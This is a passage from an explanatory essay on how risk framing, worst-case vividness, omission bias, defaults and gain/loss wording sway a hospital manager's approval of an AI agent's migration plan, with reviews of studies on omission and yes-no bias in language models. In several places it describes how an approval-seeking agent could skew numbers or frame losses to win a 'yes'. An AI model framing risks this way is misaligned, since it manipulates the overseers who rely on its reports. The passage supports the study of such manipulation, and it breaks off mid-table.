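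People may also use the size of a number as a cue, so that 1,286 deaths seem like a lot whatever the total. This fits Yamagishi's results and the bean experiments, but it wrongly predicts that 5 in 1,000 will seem riskier than 1 in 200. The bean experiments showed people both ratios at once, while Pighin's participants saw only one. That might explain why those results differ, but Yamagishi's participants did not compare formats side by side either. In 2023, Pighin and colleagues wrote that researchers had yet to establish when each effect prevails.

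For the hospital, the safest prediction is that a 3% chance of failure will worry the manager less than any of the three counts. It is less certain whether 300 in 10,000 will worry the manager more than 3 in 100. An agent that wants approval could report its own plan's risks as percentages and the risks its plan would prevent as 1 in X.

### When counts help people reason

Honest proposers need not avoid counts. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage argued in 1995 that people reason better about evidence when they receive natural frequencies, which are counts of cases as someone would meet them in a single group.

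Suppose the agent runs a test before the move. The test raises a warning for 90% of moves that would fail and for 10% of moves that would work. If it raises a warning, how likely is the move to fail? With percentages, the manager needs Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{fails} \mid \text{warning}) = \frac{0.03 \times 0.90}{0.03 \times 0.90 + 0.97 \times 0.10} \approx 0.22$$

Many people would guess close to 90%. With natural frequencies, the manager can picture 1,000 moves. Thirty would fail, and the test raises a warning for 27 of them. The other 970 would work, and the test raises a warning for 97 of those. So 27 of the 124 moves with a warning would fail, which is again about 22%. The counts already reflect how rare failure is, so the manager only has to add 27 and 97.

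*Beyond Fracture Probability* says that physicians who often made errors with conditional probabilities did much better when they received the same information expressed as natural frequencies. But Pighin (2016) argues that natural frequencies help at most a fifth of the people in the samples tested, even though major organisations recommend them for medical test results.

The counts in this example are informative because they all come from the same 1,000 moves. A count can mislead when its total is missing. "Moves like this have failed 12 times" describes a 3% risk if there were 400 moves and a 20% risk if there were 60. Adding the total may not prevent the problem. In Jie's experiment, people perceived a higher risk when told that 100,000 people had the virus than when given the equivalent rates. Mentioning the population of a billion did not reliably reduce the perceived risk.

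A count can also suggest more evidence than the proposer has. If the agent knows of 10,000 similar moves and 300 failed, the true failure rate is probably very close to 3%. If it knows of 33 moves and one failed, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 16%. A manager has good reason to react differently to these two records, because the ratios are equivalent only as statements of a probability, not as evidence for it. An agent should present "300 in 10,000" as a record only if it has data on that many moves. Otherwise, it should call the figure an estimate.

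### What common denominators and icon arrays achieve

Denominator neglect is mostly harmless when the risks being compared share a denominator. A manager who reads "30 in 1,000" and "25 in 1,000" can ignore both totals and still see which risk is greater. A common denominator also rules out writing one risk as "1 in X" and the other as a larger count. The proposer's choice of denominator can still affect how serious both risks seem, but the COVID-19 results above suggest that the choice between 100 and 1,000 matters little.

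An icon array is a grid of small symbols, one for each person or event, with the affected ones in a different colour, so it shows the total as well as the cases. For the hospital, it could show 100 squares with three in red. Pighin and colleagues tested such grids in 2011 with a Down syndrome risk of 10%. Without a grid, people rated the risk at 7.4 out of 11 when they read "1 in 10" and 5.6 when they read "10 in 100". With a grid, the ratings were 5.9 and 6.0, respectively. For the malaria risk, they tested a verbal comparison to drawing red and white balls from a jar, which did not help.

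The grid may correct people's stated perception of a risk without changing their choices. In the experiments with real money, a grid of lottery tickets left no significant difference in how likely a loss seemed. But in a separate sample asked only to choose, 47% took the gamble when the grid showed 1 losing ticket in 20, compared with 68% when it showed 5 in 100. Pighin and colleagues suggest that a single red ticket provokes a stronger emotional reaction than five. If so, a grid should use the same number of symbols for every risk.

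A picture that shows only the cases can also make denominator neglect worse. Stone (2003) found that graphs emphasising the number of people harmed made people avoid a risk more, but the effect disappeared when the graphs also showed everyone at risk.

### A plan that compares two risks

Suppose the old booking system has a 2.5% chance of breaking down this year, and the move to a new one has a 3% chance of failing. The agent could write these risks as 250 in 10,000 for the old system and 3 in 100 for the move. Ratio bias would then make the old system seem more dangerous, although its risk is lower. Writing the old system's risk as "1 in 40" might have the same effect, but through smaller numbers rather than larger ones. No one has tested such a comparison in a plan written by an AI system. A manager who asks for both risks per 1,000 will see 25 for the old system and 30 for the move, however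 the agent first wrote them.

The format of a ratio can also affect support for an improvement. In a 2022 experiment that Pighin and colleagues describe, people could give real money to either of two health campaigns that would reduce deaths equally. One campaign was described as cutting mortality "from 1 in 181 to 1 in 667", and the other "from 55 in 10,000 to 15 in 10,000". More people chose the first campaign, and it received larger donations on average. The number that changes rises by almost 500 in the first description and falls by 40 in the second.

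Risks with equal denominators can be compared directly only if the denominators count the same thing. Suppose an old system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on any given night, and a move to a new one fails in 30 cases in 1,000. The old system looks 30 times safer, but the move happens once and the old system runs every night. If breakdowns on different nights are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 306 in 1,000.

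## Vivid worst cases and the neglect of probability

A manager who reads every risk in the same format may still pay little attention to the numbers if one outcome is frightening enough. Suppose the Saturday move has a 3% chance of an ordinary failure and a 1 in 10,000 chance of permanently destroying the hospital's booking records. The agent can call the second risk "a small risk of data loss", or describe clerks at blank screens while cancer patients arrive for appointments that nobody can confirm.

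Psychologists use two ideas to explain why the second description might have more influence. The affect heuristic is the habit of judging something's risks and benefits from one overall feeling about it. Probability neglect means reacting to how bad an outcome would be with little regard for how likely it is.

### Judging risk and benefit from one feeling

Risk and benefit often rise together, because few people keep using things that are both dangerous and useless. Yet people tend to believe that the riskier something is, the less good it does. In 1994, Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic linked this belief to a person's overall feeling about the hazard. Someone who dislikes nuclear power, for example, may rate it as both dangerous and of little use.

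Finucane and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, looked for the cause of the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The relation grew stronger under time pressure, which limits analysis. In a second study, they gave people information about either the risk or the benefit of a technology, and judgments of the other changed too.

In *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (2022), Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated the risk and benefit of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives from 1 to 10. They then read a text about either the risk or the benefit of each and rated both again. The table shows the average change in whichever rating the text did not address.

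| What the text stressed | Other rating | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| High benefit | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four changes went as predicted, but learning that a technology had little benefit did not make it seem riskier. Finucane and colleagues had reported a correlation of −0.74 between changes in perceived risk and changes in perceived benefit, and the replication found −0.87 and −0.84 in its two samples. Each of the later correlations is based on only 12 group results, so they show a consistent direction rather than a large effect.

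An agent that praises its plan's benefits may therefore also make the plan seem safer, though perhaps by less than one point in ten. It is less certain that feelings cause this. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither study showed they do, and people may instead infer one judgment from the other.

### What people would pay to avoid a shock

In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) proposed that probabilities have less influence when an outcome arouses strong feelings. On their account, people react sharply when such an outcome becomes possible, but care much less whether its chance is low or high.

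In one study, people said how much they would pay to avoid an imagined experiment that carried some chance of either a $20 penalty or a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock". The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives the median answers in *Probability Neglect* (2002).

| Outcome to avoid | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

For the penalty, the median parameters of prospect theory predict prices of about $0.51 and $18.76, which are close to the answers. The theory gives a probability the same weight whatever the outcome, so it predicts the second price will be about 37 times the first in both rows. For the shock, the second price was less than 1.5 times the first. The earlier caution about extreme probabilities cannot explain why the two rows differ so much.

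People who faced real shocks paid more attention to probability. In a later experiment, 37 people chose repeatedly between a stronger shock and a more likely one, and sometimes received the shock they chose. The median probability-weighting parameter was 0.685, almost the same as the 0.69 that Tversky and Kahneman estimated for monetary losses. But the lowest probability was 1 in 6, so the experiment does not show how people treat a 1% chance of pain.

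Rottenstreich and Hsee also tested their idea on a pleasant outcome. Forty people chose between $50 and a kiss from their favourite film star. When the outcome was certain, 35% chose the kiss, and when there was a 1% chance of getting either, 70% did (Cohen's d = 0.74). *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) repeated the study with 7,218 people and found an effect of −0.08. The kiss was slightly less popular when it was unlikely (47%) than when it was certain (51%).

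The kiss study therefore no longer supports the theory. Klein and colleagues did not repeat the shock study, so its prices have not been refuted, but they deserve less confidence now that a much larger sample has contradicted the kiss study, which tested the same idea.

### Sunstein's argument and its use in policy

Sunstein first argues that people barely distinguish between small probabilities, even when calm. In one study he cites, people would pay about the same insurance premium against risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000,000. Each person saw only one of these risks, and a small probability is hard to judge on its own. But seeing several together does not always help. In another survey, over 40% of respondents offered the same amount to reduce a risk of death despite large differences in its probability. People may not even look for probabilities. In a study of hypothetical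 management decisions, participants rarely asked for them.

The second claim is that strong feelings make people even less sensitive to probability. Sunstein tested this by asking 83 law students how much they would pay to eliminate a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the question only mentioned cancer, the average was $71 for a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 and $194 for a risk ten times as high. When it described the cancer as gruesome and intensely painful, the averages were $133 and $241. The higher risk raised the average by 173% with the plain description and by 81% with the gruesome one. This fits the prediction, but the difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

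Sunstein also cites experiments that compared nuclear waste, which outrages people, with radon, a natural gas that seldom does. The outrage affected people's responses almost as much as a 4,000-fold difference in risk. But people may be outraged because somebody put the waste there, rather than because they picture its effects more vividly. The first part of Sunstein's argument therefore has better support than the second.

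People can also treat a risk as zero. When researchers told people that the chance of dying in a car accident was 0.00000025 per trip, 90% said they would not wear a seat belt. Studies of insurance have found that people will pay almost nothing to insure against a loss if its probability is below some threshold, but far more than the expected loss if it is above that threshold.

Sunstein argues that regulators should have to estimate probabilities and weigh costs against benefits, so that public fear does not decide which risks they address. American courts have moved in this direction. In a case about workplace chemicals, the Supreme Court suggested that a cancer risk of one in a billion would not justify regulation but that one in a thousand might. Sunstein also argues that a government that wants people to pay attention to a serious risk, such as smoking, should show them vivid images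 instead of statistics. He rejects the charge of manipulation as long as the government is democratically accountable, since citizens can rebel against methods they find objectionable. That defence would not cover an AI agent that used frightening images to win approval for its own plan.

His advice for calming exaggerated fears is harder to apply to approvals. He suggests changing the subject, because even reassuring discussion of an unlikely danger tends to increase concern. But a proposer who changed the subject to avoid discussing its own plan's worst case would be withholding information the approver needs.

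### When a worst case deserves extra weight

Giving a worst case more weight than its stated probability suggests can be reasonable, because the probability may be unreliable or the harm may be irreversible. Sunstein accepts the first reason in the extreme case where nobody can assign probabilities at all. He considers it reasonable then to follow the maximin principle and choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

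The hospital's move carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of losing the booking records. Suppose rebuilding them from letters and paper files would take 200,000 staff-hours. The expected loss is then 200,000 / 10,000 = 20 hours, which lowers the move's expected value from 850 hours to 830. The manager should still approve the move on the basis of expected value.

Under prospect theory's median parameters, the same risk lowers the move's score from 98 to about −77, so the median manager would refuse. A manager who ignores such a small probability still scores the move at 98 and approves. The decision may depend on whether the manager notices the risk of data loss, which the proposer partly controls.

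An unreliable probability strengthens the case for refusing only if the true figure could be much higher. The move stops being worthwhile when the chance of data loss reaches 850 / 200,000, or about 1 in 235. The manager therefore needs to believe only that the true risk is below 1 in 235, even if the agent's figure of 1 in 10,000 is wrong. About 700 similar moves without a data loss would support that with 95% confidence, whereas confirming the agent's figure would take about 30,000. If the agent has a record of only 50 moves, the manager has good reason to give the worst case more weight than the stated probability implies.

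The same doubt may justify a precaution more easily than a refusal. Suppose a complete backup would take 40 hours and make the loss reversible. If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the backup takes twice as many hours as it saves on average. But it saves more time than it takes if the risk is above 1 in 5,000, and an estimate of such a small risk could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

Irreversibility matters most when the 200,000 hours do not capture the whole loss. Some records may be impossible to rebuild, and a patient who misses treatment may suffer harm that no number of staff-hours can offset. Expected value can still guide the decision if the manager weights such harm more heavily, but people may reasonably disagree about how much more. Maximin makes that weighting unnecessary because it does not take probability into account. A manager who followed it would reject the move even if the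 chance of data loss were one in a billion, as long as refusing carried no comparable danger.

A risk that one manager can accept may also be too high when many people face it. Sunstein observes that a person may sensibly ignore a 1 in 500,000 risk that a regulator should take seriously if 200 million people face it. If 5,000 hospitals approved the same move and their risks were independent, the chance that at least one would lose its records would be about 39%. If all the moves relied on the same faulty software, many hospitals could lose their records at once.

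### Vivid disasters with and without the plan

A vivid account of how the move could destroy the records would encourage the manager to refuse. But the agent could describe the same scene, with the blank screens and the waiting patients, as the result of keeping the old system. This would encourage approval by pointing to the harm that refusing could cause. Suppose the old system's disks have a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing the records this year. Refusing is then ten times as risky as approving, but the scene is the same in both cases. Maximin also gives no reason to prefer either choice, because the two worst outcomes are equally bad.

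Sunstein makes a similar objection to the precautionary principle, which in its strong form forbids an activity until someone shows it is safe. Regulating and not regulating can both cause harm, so the principle seems to forbid both. He argues that it appears to give guidance only because people focus on one of the dangers and ignore how likely it is.

A proposer can also win approval by leaving the plan's worst case vague or omitting it. In *Worst-Case Scenarios*, Sunstein says that people are far more likely to protect themselves when someone reminds them of cases that went wrong. An approver who gets no reminder may treat the risk as zero, and one who has seen many plans succeed may also underweight it.

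A vivid disaster makes a plan especially persuasive if the plan claims to remove the danger completely. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue that people will give up too much to reduce a risk from 0.001 to zero. They connect this with "action bias", a tendency to take excessive preventive action. Hospital managers who had just read about a disk failure elsewhere might therefore approve an expensive replacement without asking how often such disks fail.

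Giving the manager a second opinion may not correct the imbalance. In an experiment by the economist Kip Viscusi, people received one high and one low estimate of a risk, one from industry and the other from government. They treated the higher estimate as more informative, whichever source gave it. A manager who did the same would lean towards refusing the move if reviewers disagreed about its risk, and towards approving it if they disagreed about the risk from the old disks.

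### How to state a worst case

Until 1986, American rules on environmental impact statements required agencies to include a worst-case analysis and "an indication of the probability or improbability of its occurrence". Environmental groups supported the requirement, partly because it drew public attention to serious harms. The government then replaced it with a duty to consider unlikely harms only where there was real evidence for them. Besides the probability that the old rule required, an approver needs to know whether anyone can undo the harm and how staff would notice that it had begun.

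For the hospital, the agent could write:

- **Worst case:** The move permanently destroys the booking records, and rebuilding them takes 200,000 staff-hours.
- **Probability:** The estimated chance is 1 in 10,000 with the move and 10 in 10,000 this year without it. The request says how many similar moves the first estimate rests on.
- **Reversibility:** Staff can restore the old system within two hours until they erase its disks at noon on Sunday. After that, nobody can recover the records.
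- **Warning sign:** The two systems contain different numbers of bookings. If this happens, staff stop the move and keep the old disks.

The warning sign is useful only if staff can check it before noon on Sunday. This layout also makes the manager more likely to ask for a change that costs almost nothing, such as keeping the old disks for another month.

Researchers have tested only some of these elements. In the experiments on nuclear waste and radon, comparisons with normal levels of risk reduced the effect of outrage only from the equivalent of a 4,000-fold difference in risk to a 2,000-fold one. The most promising explanations combined such comparisons with a risk ladder, which lists risks in order of size, and a standard for when to act. They worked best when they came from a trusted, neutral source, so the hospital's IT department would be a better author than the agent. The researchers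 measured how threatened people felt and whether they intended to act. They did not test statements about reversibility or warning signs, or ask anyone to approve a plan.

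## Presenting approval as acting, as not acting, or as avoiding a loss

A request for approval describes both the plan and the answers the manager can give. The hospital's agent can ask the manager to start the Saturday move, or to let a move already on the calendar go ahead. It can argue that approving saves 1,000 staff-hours or that refusing loses them. The plan and its figures can stay the same while the wording makes "yes" sound like something the manager does, something the manager allows, or a way to avoid a loss.

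### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal or greater harm caused by not acting. Suppose the old booking system has a 5% chance of breaking down this year. The move would remove that risk but has a 3% chance of failing, and either event would result in 4,000 lost hours. Ignoring the savings, a manager who rejects the move because they would have caused its failure treats that failure as at least 5/3, or about 1.7, times as bad as a breakdown.

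The psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron studied this in 1990 with a decision about vaccinating a child, who could die from either the flu or the vaccine's side effects. People preferred not to vaccinate even when that was as likely or more likely to result in harm, and uncertainty about the vaccine's risk made them more reluctant. A later study found the same pattern in real vaccination decisions. The manager's position is similar, because approving the move replaces an inherited risk with a smaller one that the manager has chosen.

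Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb argue that vaccination is a poor test of omission bias. People may hold fixed beliefs about matters of life and death, and many of the studies asked participants to trade off probabilities when a simple choice would have been clearer. Critics also suspected that the bias appears only when people see the active and passive versions side by side.

Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, tested that last suspicion by repeating a different classic experiment (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991). In one story, the night before a tennis final, John knows that the house salad dressing will make his stronger opponent ill. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing when his opponent orders it. In another story, a witness to a car accident harms the innocent driver either by lying to the police or by staying silent. Each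 of the 313 American participants read only one version of each story, whereas the original participants had compared both versions.

The bias still appeared. Participants rated the active harm as more immoral (d = 0.45 to 0.47) and the person who acted as more responsible (d = 0.40 to 0.53). They also thought this person had caused the harm more directly and intended it more. But they expected slightly more regret from the person who did nothing, which counts against the common idea that people avoid acting because they would regret it more.

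The wider evidence is positive but imprecise. Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled 49 effects from 21 samples and found an average effect of 0.45, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77. Their tests for publication bias gave mixed results. In related research on how positive and negative wording changes moral judgments, McDonald (2021) found an average effect of 0.50 across 146 experiments, or 0.22 after correcting for publication bias.

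Yeung and her co-authors also found stronger effects on judgments of morality and blame than on decisions. Omission bias may therefore affect how others judge the manager after a failure more than it affects the manager's own choice. But even a manager who doesn't share the bias has a personal reason to refuse if they expect more blame for a failed move than for a breakdown.

### Existing arrangements and preselected answers

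Two other tendencies often favour the same decision as omission bias. Status quo bias is a preference for the present arrangement or for an earlier choice. The default effect is the tendency to stay with whichever option applies if a person does nothing. When a move needs the manager's approval, doing nothing keeps the old system, so all three favour refusing. When the move will run unless the manager cancels it, status quo bias still favours the old system, but omission bias and the default effect favour letting the move run.

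| Tendency | Move runs only if the manager approves | Move runs unless the manager cancels |
|---|---|---|
| Omission bias | Refuse | Let it run |
| Default effect | Refuse | Let it run |
| Status quo bias | Refuse | Cancel |

The last cell applies if the manager still sees the old system as the status quo. A manager who has had the new system on the calendar for months may feel that cancelling it is the change.

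In 1988, William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser demonstrated status quo bias by showing that people favour an option more when it is described as the current arrangement. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of their scenarios with 627 Americans. Describing an option as current made it more popular for a budget, an investment portfolio and a college job, but had no clear effect on the choice of a car's colour. People in the original study favoured the current option even though the scenarios ruled out the cost of switching. In other situations, that preference can be sensible, because changes take time and their results are less certain.

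Defaults can have large effects, though not everywhere. Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein (2003) found that 82% of people agreed to become organ donors when the form enrolled them automatically, compared with 42% when they had to opt in. *Defaults versus framing* (Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues, 2023) confirmed that effect with 1,920 participants. When the same people decided whether to hear about future health surveys, however, the preselected answer made no detectable difference, but more people agreed when the option read "Notify me" than when it read "Do NOT notify me". Managers may therefore approve a move more often when a button says "Run the move" than when a box says "Do not run the move", even if both allow the same two answers.

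### "Start the migration" or "let the scheduled migration proceed"

The agent can ask the manager to approve the migration by writing "Start the migration on Saturday?" or "The migration is scheduled for Saturday. Let it proceed?" If nothing runs until the manager says yes, both requests offer the same choice. Omission bias could still make the second easier to approve, because a failure would seem to come from a process already under way.

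The second request could also mean that the migration will run unless the manager cancels it. In that case, a manager who is on holiday or misses the message would approve the migration by not replying, rather than refuse it. The manager can find out which is meant by asking what happens if nobody replies.

Preparation can also change the decision. In the earlier example with the vendor's update, the move was 50 hours worse than waiting. Suppose the agent has already begun to prepare, and undoing the preparation would take 100 hours. Compared with never having begun, going ahead now loses 50 hours and cancelling loses 100. The manager should therefore refuse to start this move but allow it once the preparation is done. These answers are consistent because the facts differ. This is why an agent should ask for approval before doing preparation that would take a lot of work to undo.

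The moral difference between acting and not acting depends on what people intended and knew. People who cause harm by acting have usually intended and known more than people who fail to prevent it, so it often makes sense to blame them more. These differences mostly disappear when a manager approves something. Whether the manager allows the move or orders it, they have read the same request, know the same risks and have the authority to stop it, so allowing it is just as much a decision.

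Many people also believe that harming someone is worse than failing to prevent equal harm, even when knowledge and intentions are the same. A manager might refuse the move for that reason if it could hurt patients whom the old system would have served safely. This principle is easy to confuse with a simple preference for doing nothing. Baron and Goodwin (2020) note in *Consequences, norms, and inaction* that in standard moral dilemmas, the option that follows a moral rule is also the option of not acting.

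Reversing the default helps to separate an objection to the plan's effects from a response to the form of the request. A manager who objects to what the move to a new booking system might do to patients should refuse to start it, and should also cancel it if it is already scheduled. A manager who would refuse to start the move but would let a scheduled one go ahead, with the same costs and consequences, is responding to the form of the request. A defender of the moral distinction between acting and not acting could reply that cancelling is also an act, and that it exposes patients to the old system's risks. That reply has less force for a manager who is responsible for the booking system whichever one the hospital uses.

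### Omission bias in language models

Models that review plans can have the same bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models' answers to moral dilemmas with people's. According to its preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, the first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. When a moral rule conflicted with cost-benefit reasoning, the models usually endorsed inaction, and did so more than people did. A second study with 490 people replicated this result. Every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", which people did not, so rephrasing the question could change a model's decision even when the physical action stayed the same.

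In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) built a larger test that closely resembles the hospital's two requests. They used GPT-5 to rewrite ambiguous moral scenarios in pairs with opposite defaults. In one pair, a person owes money to a relative. The first version asks whether to initiate the repayment, and the second asks whether to cancel a bank transfer that will repay the debt tomorrow. If a model answers "no" to both, the debt stays unpaid in the first version and is repaid in the second, so its answers don't consistently favor or oppose repayment. Lee and colleagues count two "no" answers as omission bias and two "yes" answers as action bias.

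They tested eight models in their main study and five more as a supplement. The table shows some of the results for 218 pairs.

| Model | No to both | Yes to both | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% |
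| Grok 4.3 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |
| GPT-4o | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% |

In all three model families where Lee and colleagues compared two sizes, the larger model less often said "no" to both questions in a pair, choosing inaction each time. That rate alone is not enough to show that a model's decisions are consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash rarely chose inaction twice, but it chose action twice in more than a fifth of pairs, so its decisions still depended on the default.

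These rates overstate how often the problem would arise in ordinary use. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios where a model gave conflicting answers when playing advocates of five moral philosophies, because they expected hard cases to reveal more bias. The eight main models answered "no" to both in 30% of these cases, compared with 17% in a random sample from the full set. The scenarios also concern moral conflicts, such as whether to end an injured deer's suffering, and a system change may not involve one.

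A more serious problem is that "no" always meant inaction in this test, so a model that simply favours the word "no" would seem to have omission bias. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) shows that such preferences can be strong. Huang asked ten recent models about 20 moral dilemmas in 1.35 million trials, varying whether the question asked about approving or opposing an action, which answer came first, and what the answers were called. On a scale from −1 to 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 towards "no", of which −0.70 came from the word itself and −0.21 from the order of the answers. Some of its omission bias in the table may therefore be a preference for the word "no".

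GPT-5.6 Luna had almost no such preference for "yes" or "no". But it tended to affirm whatever the question proposed, whether that was approving or opposing an action. It still did so when neutral labels such as A and B replaced "yes" and "no". *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) had already found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could alter models' moral judgments.

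Lee and colleagues also tried four prompts on their eight main models. Asking the models to think step by step reduced the average rate of "no" to both from 30% to 14%, and asking them to state a general moral principle first reduced it to 21%. The rate rose to 40% when the models had to give a tentative answer and then argue against it, and to 57% when they had to give a tentative answer and then imagine the opposite default. Lee and colleagues suggest that an early answer favours inaction and that the later reasoning justifies that answer.

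The helpful prompts also raised the rate of "yes" to both, from 6% to 14% for thinking step by step and to 11% for stating a principle. Stating a principle had the opposite effect on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, whose rate of "no" to both rose from 49% to 90%.

The hospital could instead ask its reviewing model separately whether to start the move and whether to cancel it if it were already scheduled. If the answers lead to different outcomes with the same costs, the software should send the request to the manager. The hospital could also let the model describe its decision in its own words. When Huang did this and had two other models record the decisions, the two agreed on 99.3% of them. Free-form answers remove the bias toward the words "yes" and "no", but Huang did not test whether they remove omission bias.

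### "Approve and save" or "refuse and lose"

In goal framing, an agent can argue for a plan by describing the benefit of approving it or the disadvantage of refusing it. Approving can bring a good outcome or avoid a bad one, and refusing can miss a good outcome or bring a bad one, so the agent has four ways to make the same case.

| | Mentions a good outcome | Mentions a bad outcome |
|---|---|---|
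| Gain-framed | "Approve and save 1,000 hours" | "Approve and avoid wasting 1,000 hours" |
| Loss-framed | "Refuse and miss a saving of 1,000 hours" | "Refuse and lose 1,000 hours" |

"Approve and avoid wasting 1,000 hours" counts as gain-framed even though it mentions waste, because it describes what happens if the manager complies.

Most of the evidence comes from health campaigns. O'Keefe and Jensen (2009), in *The Relative Persuasiveness of Gain-Framed and Loss-Framed Messages*, pooled 53 comparisons, with 9,145 participants, of messages that encouraged people to check for diseases. Loss-framed messages were more persuasive, but the correlation was only 0.039, although researchers had expected a large advantage. If half of all readers complied overall, about 52% would comply after a loss-framed message and 48% after a gain-framed one. The advantage was statistically significant for breast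 cancer checks but not for any other kind. Their 2006 review found a correlation of 0.03 across 34 studies, which could be due to chance.

Single experiments are much less reliable. One with 33 people found a correlation of 0.476 in favour of loss framing, and another with 66 found 0.443 in favour of gain framing. The largest, with 2,201 people, found 0.035 in favour of loss framing, very close to the average. A manager or developer who read only one of the small experiments could easily conclude that one wording has a strong effect.

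A loss-framed message may also make people feel worse. In a 2022 paper, Dorison and colleagues compared gain-framed and loss-framed messages about COVID-19 in 84 countries. The loss-framed messages made people more anxious and had little other effect.

### Why loss aversion does not settle the matter

Loss aversion seems to predict that "refuse and lose 1,000 hours" will persuade people more than describing the same hours as a gain. With the median parameters, a certain saving of 1,000 hours is worth 437 more units of subjective value than refusing if the manager compares both options with the present. The difference is 982 units if the manager compares them as if the hospital already had those hours.

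But this prediction also assumes that the word "lose" changes the baseline. A manager who knows that the hospital has never had the 1,000 hours may read "lose" as a stronger way of saying "not gain". The comparison then stays at 437 against 0 under both wordings, and loss aversion does not apply. The near-zero results suggest that messages rarely change the baseline enough to matter.

Even if the baseline did change, the wider margin would matter only to a manager who was close to refusing. Persuasion also depends on whether readers believe the message and how they react to being warned, and the value function includes neither factor.

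Health researchers often relied on another part of prospect theory, the tendency to take risks when outcomes look like losses. They reasoned that a medical check is risky because it might reveal a disease, so loss-framed messages should encourage it. But the check doesn't create the disease, and a person who skips it may face the greater risk. Deciding whether to have a check therefore differs from the disease problem, where both wordings compare a certain result with an uncertain one, and the large effect in that problem gives little reason to expect a large effect for medical checks.

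"Refuse and lose 1,000 hours" may also be inaccurate for the hospital. If refusing changes nothing, the hospital misses a possible saving but loses nothing it has. Both slogans leave out the 3% chance that the hospital will lose 4,000 hours if it approves.

### AI explanations that stress the cost of not complying

An experiment with AI advice gives more reason for concern than the health campaigns do. Cabitza (2027), in *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support*, reports a controlled experiment with 52 obstetric nurses and 15 clinical scenarios. An AI system recommended a diagnosis and explained it by the benefits of following the advice, by the disadvantages of not following it, or neutrally. Nurses diagnosed more accurately with either of the first two explanations than with the neutral one.

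Explanations that stressed costs also increased appropriate reliance, which Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) define as accepting correct AI advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Cabitza calls the increase dramatic, though the abstract gives no figure. The same explanations increased automation bias, the tendency to defer to an AI system even when it is wrong.

A general increase in acceptance can raise both appropriate responses and accepted errors. Suppose that an AI system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct, and that nurses accept 70% of the correct ones and 70% of the wrong ones. They respond appropriately 62 times, by accepting 56 correct recommendations and rejecting 6 wrong ones. If a new explanation raises both acceptance rates to 90%, appropriate responses rise to 74, but accepted errors also rise, from 14 to 18. If only 40 of the 100 recommendations were correct,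 the same change would reduce appropriate responses from 46 to 42.

These invented figures show why Cabitza's support for such explanations depends on the AI being reliable, and why a rise in appropriate reliance does not prove that nurses became better at telling good advice from bad. Campagner (2026) makes a related point with four medical studies covering 330 clinicians and about 15,000 decisions. Clinicians' final decisions matched the AI's advice up to 81% of the time, but how appropriately they relied on it varied.

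Cabitza's result is compatible with O'Keefe and Jensen's, because their participants read general messages about their own health, while the nurses received advice on particular patients. An explanation that names the danger of ignoring a recommendation may also give a nurse clinical information that a neutral explanation leaves out, and this could account for some of the effect. The study had 52 nurses from one specialty, so the size of any effect is uncertain and the result may not extend to other professions.

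Generalizing from diagnoses to plans is also a large step. Researchers could compare each nurse's answer with a known diagnosis, but nobody knows on Friday whether the Saturday move will succeed. The AI system in the experiment advised on a patient's condition, while the hospital's agent is arguing for its own plan. If explanations that stress the losses from refusing raise acceptance of good and bad plans alike, an agent that learns to use them will get more approvals without making better plans.

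## Approving risky recovery plans after a loss

Suppose the Saturday move fails, despite its 97% chance of working, and the hospital loses 4,000 staff-hours. The agent then proposes to rebuild the new booking system. The rebuild has a 25% chance of saving 4,000 hours, which would cancel the loss, and a 75% chance of wasting another 1,500, which would bring the loss to 5,500. The expected result is 0.75 × −5,500 = −4,125 hours, so the rebuild is 125 hours worse on average than accepting the loss.

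The manager may approve the rebuild anyway if they measure outcomes from before the failure, because refusing then means a certain loss that only the rebuild could avoid. If they measure from the present, refusing loses nothing and the rebuild will probably waste 1,500 hours. The table gives the scores under prospect theory's median parameters.

| Counted from | Accept the loss | Rebuild | Median manager's answer |
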